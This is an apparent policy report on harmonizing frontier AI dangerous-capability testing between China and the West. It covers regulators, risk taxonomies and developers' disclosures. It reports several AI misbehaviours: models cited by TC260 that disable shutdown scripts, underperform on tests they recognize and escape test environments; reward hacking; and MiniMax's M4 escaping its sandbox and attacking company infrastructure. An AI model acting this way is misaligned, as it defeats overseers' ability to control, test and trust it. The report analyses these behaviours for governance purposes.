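# China's Role in Harmonizing Frontier AI Capability Assessment

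## Who tests frontier AI models in China and in the West

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. In China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, governments, research laboratories and developers test these models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. But Chinese and Western testers rank the risks differently, use different tests and rarely exchange results, so each side has difficulty using the other's findings.

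Harmonization means making the assessments similar enough that one party can understand and use another's results. It is needed because many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or modify the model. A dangerous ability in such a model becomes a problem for other countries as soon as the model is released.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

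A dangerous capability assessment is a test of whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. In everyday use, the term also covers some related tests that measure different things. Testers sort severe harms into risk domains, which they test separately. The usual domains are cyberattack, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

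A capability test measures the most a model can do. For example, a tester might set up a server with a known flaw, give the model ordinary hacking tools and record whether it breaks in. The tester tries to get the best performance out of the model, so a refusal counts as a failed measurement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions an early British plan for a test of this kind, which would find out whether language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack.

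A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester might set a programming task that has no honest solution, leave the answer key in a nearby folder, and count how often the model copies the key instead of reporting failure. That count may be too low if the model recognizes the test (evaluation awareness) and behaves better than it would in actual use.

In a safeguard test, the tester poses as a malicious user to see whether the model's refusals and filters work. For example, the tester might ask for a nerve agent recipe, first directly and then as part of a short story or role-play. The model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines.

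These results are not interchangeable. A model with a 98% refusal rate may have expert knowledge of chemistry or none at all. A refusal rate is even weaker evidence for an open-weight model, because anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing. Much of the difficulty in comparing Chinese and Western results comes from "safety" scores that are refusal rates on one side and measures of ability on the other.

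### Chinese bodies with authority, and Chinese bodies with skill

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has more direct power over AI services than any other Chinese agency. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to carry out security assessments, and services able to sway public opinion must also register with the regulator. Singer and colleagues describe the assessments as focused mainly on politically sensitive content. In the terms above, this is largely safeguard testing, for a kind of harm that Western testers do not look for.

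The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology steers the technology sector and has its own research institutes. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the documents that companies and regulators use to decide what counts as an adequate assessment. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main official list of AI risks. TC260's documents matter because enforcement agencies rely on them, though the committee cannot punish anyone itself.

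Most of the technical skill is elsewhere. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the industry ministry, both tests models and convened the industry's voluntary safety commitments. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also run evaluations. According to Singer and colleagues, the three institutions' tests range from screening for outputs that Beijing considers harmful to the national image to checking whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality and nature of the evaluations are sometimes unclear.

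Shanghai AI Laboratory came closest to Western practice in the summer of 2025, when it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and then test results for Chinese and foreign models. Concordia AI is a Beijing organization outside government that works on AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary by the same authors as the Carnegie paper, called this a significant step. Until then, Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to deception by models or to the spread of CBRN weapons. The commentary also judged the Chinese work far less mature than that of the US and UK.

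The Chinese regulator that can keep a service off the market tests mainly for content, while the laboratories that test for weapons knowledge have no authority to block a model's release. Foreign testers therefore have to discuss methods with the laboratories and ask the regulator what Beijing will require.

### Why CnAISDA is a network

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed organizations that several countries have set up to study and reduce AI risks.

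Its origins go back to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two such institutes. China attended and signed the summit's declaration on catastrophic risk. Some well-connected Chinese experts then wanted an institute of their own, and several discussed the idea publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July, the Communist Party leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision and regulation system, without specifying which risks it meant. According to Singer and colleagues, competing groups then set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later led a municipal institute in Beijing.

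CnAISDA, launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, shares the role among several institutions instead of giving it to one. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and all members keep their separate identities. The last word of its Chinese name means "network". Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, explain the design as a way for the government to avoid picking a winner among institutions with overlapping claims. They also think the leadership backed the body mainly to secure a seat in international discussions, and wanted no binding safety requirements that might slow Chinese developers. These are interpretations, since the government has not published its reasons. Canada, France and India had also divided the role among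 existing institutions.

CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. AI Frontiers reported that in 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs it, but the exact relationship was unclear. CnAISDA did not test models itself, so anyone seeking test results would have to get them from its members.

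### The Western testers

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk pointed out. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is still commonly known as CAISI, the name on its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

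CAISI tests US models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also evaluates adversaries' systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence. It is also charged with securing US dominance of international standards, which is awkward for a potential partner in writing common tests.

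The US center for AI safety is weak at the moment. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, though others expect it to bring the center more prominence and money.

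The better-funded British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also depends on developers' consent. Its most useful contribution to harmonization so far may be Inspect, free software it publishes that anyone can use to run evaluations.

Unlike the American and British testers, the EU AI Office operates under a statute, the AI Act. It is part of the European Commission and oversees the act's rules for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Office can demand information or run its own evaluation. A Chinese company that places such a model on the European market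 has the same duties as an American one.

Developers' own teams, though, do most of the testing before release. They have the earliest access to a model, including versions without safeguards, and they set their own thresholds, the test results at which they have said they will act. Outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a pact with the White House in September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The pact is voluntary, and by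 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

### The US executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second American testing track beside CAISI's. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which can be well before public release. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license.

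CAISI's part in this is small. The order mentions its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only as a body to consult, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new assessments to build on CAISI's existing ones. In August the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

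The White House declared its voluntary AI testing framework final on August 3 but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed several unknowns, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

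People still disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Ten days after signing the order, the administration put two Anthropic models under export controls, and critics said this amounted to a licensing system, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The order does little to help compare results with China. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and the threshold is secret, so a Chinese laboratory could not match it. The framework also leaves out open models, the Chinese models that matter most abroad. One Washington AI consultant said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for them.

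### Degrees of harmonization

Harmonization can mean anything from a shared glossary to relying on a rival's laboratory, so it helps to separate the degrees.

The least demanding is a **common vocabulary**. Both sides know what the other means by "loss of control" or "safeguard test", and which of their risk categories overlap. This takes no trust and no access to models, only care. (The Chinese word *anquan*, for one, covers both "safety" and "security".)

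Similar scores mean similar things when testers use **comparable methods**, which requires tasks of equal difficulty, the same tools and number of attempts, and the same scoring rules. Shanghai AI Laboratory took a step toward this by running its 2025 tests on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. AI Frontiers noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the tests as converging with American and British work. Shared software standardizes how a test runs, but the testers still choose the tasks and decide how hard to push the model.

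**Exchanged results** are findings that each side gives the other, ideally with enough detail to check them. Publication is a limited form of exchange, and CAISI's silence has limited it further. The two sides can exchange results before their methods are comparable, but the recipient then has to work out what the numbers mean.

One side **accepts** the other's results when it acts on them without repeating the test. For example, UK AISI might skip its own biology test of a new model because CAICT had already run one. This would require confidence in the other side's competence and honesty, and some way to verify both.

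A comparison of frontier AI testing in China and the West must begin by matching the risk categories each side uses. The next step is to read what Chinese developers promise and disclose, and what Chinese evaluation bodies report. Where these documents lack information, testers abroad can run the open-weight Chinese models directly, though they need to assess results in Chinese and English separately.

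A shared baseline would be a minimum set of risk domains, tests and reporting rules that Chinese and Western bodies both accept. Building one starts with red lines (the abilities, behaviors or uses of AI that the parties say must never occur) and with turning them into testable criteria. The tests then need a route into international standards bodies and talks between governments, and through the organizations that already connect evaluators on both sides. The baseline's contents also depend on which results can cross the border under legal and political restrictions, and on whether Western governments decide that sharing them serves their own security.

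## Comparing the risk categories

Chinese and Western lists of AI risks overlap more than their headings suggest. The EU and the American developers sort risks by type of catastrophe, so a biological attack and a cyberattack have separate headings. TC260, the standards committee behind China's main official list, sorts them by origin: a defect in the technology, someone's use of it, or its wider effects on society. One Western category can therefore appear in several parts of the Chinese document.

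We can map one list onto the other by comparing what the model does in each entry and what harm follows, rather than comparing headings. Two entries match if a single test would give both sides the information they want. They match partly if the test would cover only some of one side's concerns. An entry is unmatched if the other side lists nothing like it.

### The Western lists

The EU's list is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

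- CBRN: the model makes it much easier to build or use these weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- Cyber offense: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Loss of control: the possible causes in the Code include deception, self-replication and AI systems that improve other AI systems on their own.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

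The leading American developers use similar lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers under the same four headings. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research.

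These lists also set a high threshold for severity. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests models, drew on both this law and the EU Code for an example framework that developers can adapt. TC260 sets no severity threshold, and its list ranges from invented facts in a chatbot's answer to threats to human survival.

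### The TC260 framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy. The framework is not binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in a state television interview that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 杭州网, 2026).

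TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its application. It already covered much of the Western list. Its entry on "dual-use" technology warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and also covered cyberweapons. Another entry raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework said less about open models, and its main concern there was that a flaw in a foundation model would pass to every model that developers built on it.

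Version 2.0 (September 2025) added a third class, "derivative" risks, for the effects of AI on employment, ethics and society. It also gave weapons knowledge its own entry. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern, particularly about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The drafters also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's basic principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary for the regulator's website, China Daily reported.

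TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes but gives much more space to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Agents, "embodied" AI such as robots, and attacks on computer networks now have their own sections. TC260 distinguishes three problems with network attacks: unskilled attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in plain language, defenses that rely on fixed rules are falling behind, and an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system that blocks it.

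The new version is also more specific about open-weight models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The same entry criticizes closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

The entry on unexpected model behavior matters most for testers. TC260 describes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, recognized a test and deliberately did worse on it, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior casts doubt on safety evaluations themselves. Most of these behaviors are propensities, which a refusal rate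 would miss.

CBRN is less prominent in the new version's account of recent developments. The preface singles out automated cyberattacks, harm spreading from networks into the physical world, and AI that improves itself, but does not mention weapons. A day after the release, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. According to 钛媒体's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？*, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China took all inherent and derivative risks seriously and pointed to the new framework, but he did not say how China assesses this one.

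### Why the grades do not convert

Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, as noted in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Under version 3.0, the grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. Companies and regulators then choose measures to suit the grade.

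Under the three Chinese criteria, the same model could get a low grade as a shopping assistant and a high one in the control room of a power grid. A Western capability threshold depends only on what the model can do. A model that can give a novice serious help with a pathogen has crossed the threshold, whoever is using it and for whatever purpose. Of the Chinese criteria, only the level of intelligence resembles such a threshold.

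A Chinese grade is not much use to a Western tester without the test results behind it. The scheme also fits open-weight models badly, because at release nobody knows where people will run the model or how many will use it.

### The categories side by side

The table matches the entries by content, using the most specific wording in any version of the TC260 framework. The column for American developers covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

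| Risk | TC260 framework | EU Code | US developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge (1.0, 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Matched |
| Cyber offense | Spread of attack skills; agents that attack on their own (3.0) | Yes | Yes | Matched |
| Loss of control | Deception, resisting shutdown, escape from human control (3.0) | Yes | Yes | Matched |
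| Automated AI research | Self-improving AI, in the preface (3.0) | Part of loss of control | Yes, under various headings | Partly matched |
| Harmful manipulation | "Cognitive warfare" (1.0); emotional manipulation by robots (3.0) | Yes | Some | Partly matched |
| Removable safeguards in open models | A model risk (3.0) | A factor that worsens other risks | Not a separate domain | Partly matched |
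| Prohibited political content | "Illegal information" (3.0) | No | No | Unmatched |
| Accidents with robots | Embodied AI (3.0) | No | No | Unmatched |
| Foreign technology cut-offs | Supply chain risk (3.0) | No | No | Unmatched |
| Bias and invented facts | Algorithm and model risks (3.0) | Not among the four | No | Unmatched |

Every Western category has at least a partial Chinese counterpart, but several Chinese categories have no Western one, partly because the table compares a general Chinese list with Western lists of catastrophes. European law does cover biased algorithms and dangerous machines, but not under the Code's four systemic risks. The entry on technology cut-offs, by contrast, covers the use of export controls by "certain countries" to block others' access to chips and software. This is a complaint about American policy, and no model test could measure it.

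The categories match less closely than they appear to in the table. On CBRN, the Chinese wording adds missiles and leaves out radiological weapons, although a test of biological or chemical knowledge would serve both sides. Loss of control is harder to compare. The Chinese term, *shikong*, covers both an office agent that malfunctions and an AI that nobody can stop, and 3.0 spreads the subject over all three classes of risk. A Chinese report of good results on "preventing loss of control" may therefore cover only an agent's access permissions, so anyone comparing results would need to see the tasks.

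### Political content

Political content ranks high as a risk in China because the regulator can keep a service off the market over it. TC260's 2024 basic security requirements for generative AI services list 31 content risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sheehan and Singer also stress the Party's focus on controlling information.

Harmful manipulation is the Western category closest to China's content risks, and the two overlap. Both sides have reason to worry about a model that can write personalized lies that change how thousands of people vote. But a model that gives an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown fails a Chinese content check, and no Western framework would count that as a risk. The manipulation test measures how well a model persuades, while the content check detects forbidden material in its answers. A shared test could cover persuasion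 and leave forbidden content to Chinese law.

Chinese scores still include political content even if a shared list leaves it out. Suppose a Chinese test has 900 political prompts and 100 about weapons. A model that refuses every political prompt but only half of the weapons prompts gets a refusal rate of 95%, which looks reassuring but hides a serious failure on weapons. Western readers need a separate score for each category to use such a result.

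### Automated AI research

Western developers watch for models that can do the work of AI researchers, because such models could make AI progress too fast for safety work to keep up. To test for this, a developer might ask a model to speed up the training of a small language model, then compare its result with a human expert's.

The Western lists do not agree on where AI self-improvement belongs. The EU Code lists it as one possible cause of loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 made "AI self-improvement" a separate category, but the four tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework* have no separate heading for it. Google DeepMind had a separate domain for machine learning research until April 2026, when it merged that domain with the one for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier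 Safety Framework v3.1*.

In China, TC260 raises the subject in the preface to 3.0, where it writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and asks whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This is close to the Western worry, but it concerns AI as a whole. The framework's entries on model and agent risks include nothing about a model's skill at AI research, so they would not prompt a Chinese developer to test for it.

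A shared list could give automated AI research its own entry under loss of control, which would fit the EU Code and make the concern in the Chinese preface measurable. But results may be hard to get, because a high score would also reveal to competitors how much a developer's own research is about to speed up.

### Are Chinese priorities converging on Western ones?

Official Chinese statements have moved in that direction. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported the ranking. It also covered a government white paper on arms control from the same period, which discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not other CBRN risks or the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

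The tone changed in 2026. In February, the state research institute CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and was looking for encouraging statements, but Xi's words are clear enough. In September, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI led its Brief #28 with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks and "AIxBio" risks, which arise where AI meets biology.

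TC260 used similar language in Framework 3.0 the same month. Besides its question about self-improving AI, the framework calls for prompt action against dangers to human survival and research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. One of its principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

The think tank's ranking is thus the oldest piece of this evidence and may be out of date. But officials can warn about loss of control and take it seriously while still putting other things first, and 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the government had not made up its mind about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful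 but governable. Diplomacy may also have influenced 3.0, which came out only weeks before a summit between Xi and Trump.

The documents that tell companies what to do show much less sign of convergence. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks, as AI Safety in China pointed out. The committee's 90-page report on agents identifies 11 threats, mostly everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report also includes some measures for limiting an agent's autonomy and for human intervention.

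Officials' comments on 3.0 suggest the same thing. In a report by the state media outlet 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, of the regulator's data and technology center, listed the tests that China most needs to add: routine checks for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. None of these would show whether a model can help build a weapon. In the same report, another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Such a system could handle dangerous capability tests if Beijing required them.

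There is also no single Western position for China to converge on. The EU Code lists loss of control as one of its four systemic risks, and preventing it is a guiding principle of the Chinese framework, but CAISI does not include it among its examples of the "demonstrable risks" it focuses on. At least on paper, China is closer to the EU on this point than the United States is.

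## Reading what Chinese developers promise and disclose

A developer's documents can show what it promised to test, which results would stop a release, what it found and what it did in response. Chinese developers made promises early but published rules for stopping a release and results of dangerous capability tests later, mostly in the second half of 2026 and mostly about cyberattacks.

### Three sets of promises

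At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories promised to test their models for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each also promised to explain all this in a safety framework, to be published before the Paris summit in February 2025.

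In December 2024, an industry alliance under CAICT released China's AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) before release, and be open about their safety practices. AI Frontiers found that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. But it sets no thresholds and no deadline for publishing a framework, so it is hard to show that a company has broken its commitments.

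CnAISDA reissued the Chinese commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

The record of compliance is poor. In 2025, AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled their commitments, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F, while the best grade, Anthropic's, was a C+. In December 2025 it added Alibaba and graded the Chinese companies in the D range. The institute cautioned that its index rewards voluntary self-governance, which is less customary in China, where the state already regulates AI. The grades are therefore better evidence of what a company publishes than of how dangerous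 its models are.

Whether a company has signed a commitment is a poor predictor of what it will disclose. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments or join the 2025 round, but in December 2026 it published something close to what the Seoul signatories had promised.

### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its "systemic risk" policy on its website, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU Code covers the same risks but also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and it too uses the term "systemic risk." A European tester can read DeepSeek's list without first converting its categories, a step that TC260's framework requires.

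According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's evaluators must answer three questions in order before a release: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek therefore plans separate tests of capability, propensity and safeguards. Its definition of loss of control includes deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and building or improving AI models independently, so the policy, unlike TC260's framework, would prompt tests of automated AI research.

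DeepSeek then compares the model with two references, the strongest open-weight model anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API (a connection for other software). It does this separately for each risk domain:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after standard safety checks.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyze how close it comes to a red line, reduce the risks, consider a phased rollout and get approval from its ethics committee.
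- **L3:** the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the committee approves.

A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would therefore be rated L3 for cyber. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

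The case for relative tiers is that a model weaker than one already available adds little danger. But the L1 ceiling rises each time a company releases a more dangerous open-weight model, and DeepSeek can then release models under standard checks that would previously have needed the committee's approval. If several developers reasoned this way, each release could look harmless next to the last one while the total danger grew. A Western threshold such as "gives a novice serious help with a pathogen" does not change when other models are released. The red lines could provide a similarly stable threshold for L2 and L3 models, but ChinaTechNews noted that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment there and sets no fixed numerical limits.

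The policy also requires a test without guardrails for every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish. As 刘 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the filters on DeepSeek's servers are not released with the weights, so a test with the filters on would evaluate a different product from the one published. DeepSeek is right to add the test without guardrails, though a malicious user would also retrain the model to stop refusing. A tester abroad should ask DeepSeek whether its evaluators also retrain the model in this way.

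DeepSeek's evaluation team is independent of the team that manages releases. The company's ethics committee has at least seven members from management, product and operations as well as security, legal and policy, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Outside experts attend only when the company invites them. 刘 doubted that any AI company would keep to such rules once they cost it money.

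Outsiders will see only part of the process. Future model cards (the documents published with a model) must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The first L2 or L3 model card will show how much DeepSeek discloses in practice.

DeepSeek had earlier published an explanation of how its models work and how it trains them. Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek also warned of invented facts and abuse. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a fairly frank account of the training data, including the admission that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This account helps in judging a model's origins, but doesn't show whether the model can break into a network.

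DeepSeek has also disclosed ways of reducing reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by copying the answer key. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods in Brief #30, in October 2026. This work matters to evaluators because a model that learned to game its grader in training may also game a safety test. To compare DeepSeek with a Western developer, evaluators would need the rate of reward hacking before and after the fix, on tasks both sides can run.

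### Z.ai and the two-week delay

Z.ai has come closest to reporting a dangerous capability the way Western developers do. On August 14, 2026, it warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and published its scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. In CyberGym, an AI agent gets the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Foreign laboratories can repeat this test of a model's ability.

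Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The precedent probably matters more than the delay itself. Two weeks gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws with the model's help, but attackers get the same model afterwards. Z.ai trained it to reject malicious requests while still helping with defensive testing, but users who have the weights can undo that training. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the tests were over, which suggests that it expected to release the weights whatever its partners found. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and that requirement has no end date.

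The scores were also good advertising. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Customers pay for a model that finds flaws in their software, so a developer gains by publishing a high cyber score. No customer pays for help with a pathogen, which may be why Chinese developers have started by disclosing cyber results. It is also a reason not to expect them to publish biology results without outside pressure.

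Z.ai's older documentation used a much weaker method. Its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 gave results on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about ethics, health, privacy, bias and illegal acts. Like a refusal rate, a SafetyBench score doesn't measure what the model can do.

### Moonshot and MiniMax: removing abilities before release

On October 24, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI said that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and that it planned to publish the model's weights by November 4 (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

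How easily a user could undo this change depends on how Moonshot made it. If Moonshot only trained the model to refuse hacking requests, a user can easily reverse that. If it kept the relevant material out of training, or trained the model to forget it, a user would have to teach the model again, which is harder. Scores on the same hacking tasks before the change, after it, and after someone has tried to retrain the model would show how much hacking ability the model lost and how much of it a user could restore. Without those scores, readers can't tell what "reduced" means.

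Moonshot had reported safety tests before, in its 2025 paper on Kimi K2, but they tested the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. Moonshot used an automated red-teaming tool to send the model harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons, first plainly and then in disguise. The company counted the acceptable answers and compared the results with those of other Chinese open-weight models.

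MiniMax disclosed more in December 2026 about the capabilities of its new model, M4. The company said that during testing and training, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used code, escaped from its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the state-run Global Times). MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to approved research institutions in China.

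These admissions are unusually alarming for any developer to make. They also create a problem for harmonization, because a foreign laboratory that downloads the public version will test a weaker model than the one that prompted the warning. Only MiniMax and its chosen Chinese partners can check the original findings.

### Alibaba closes its flagship

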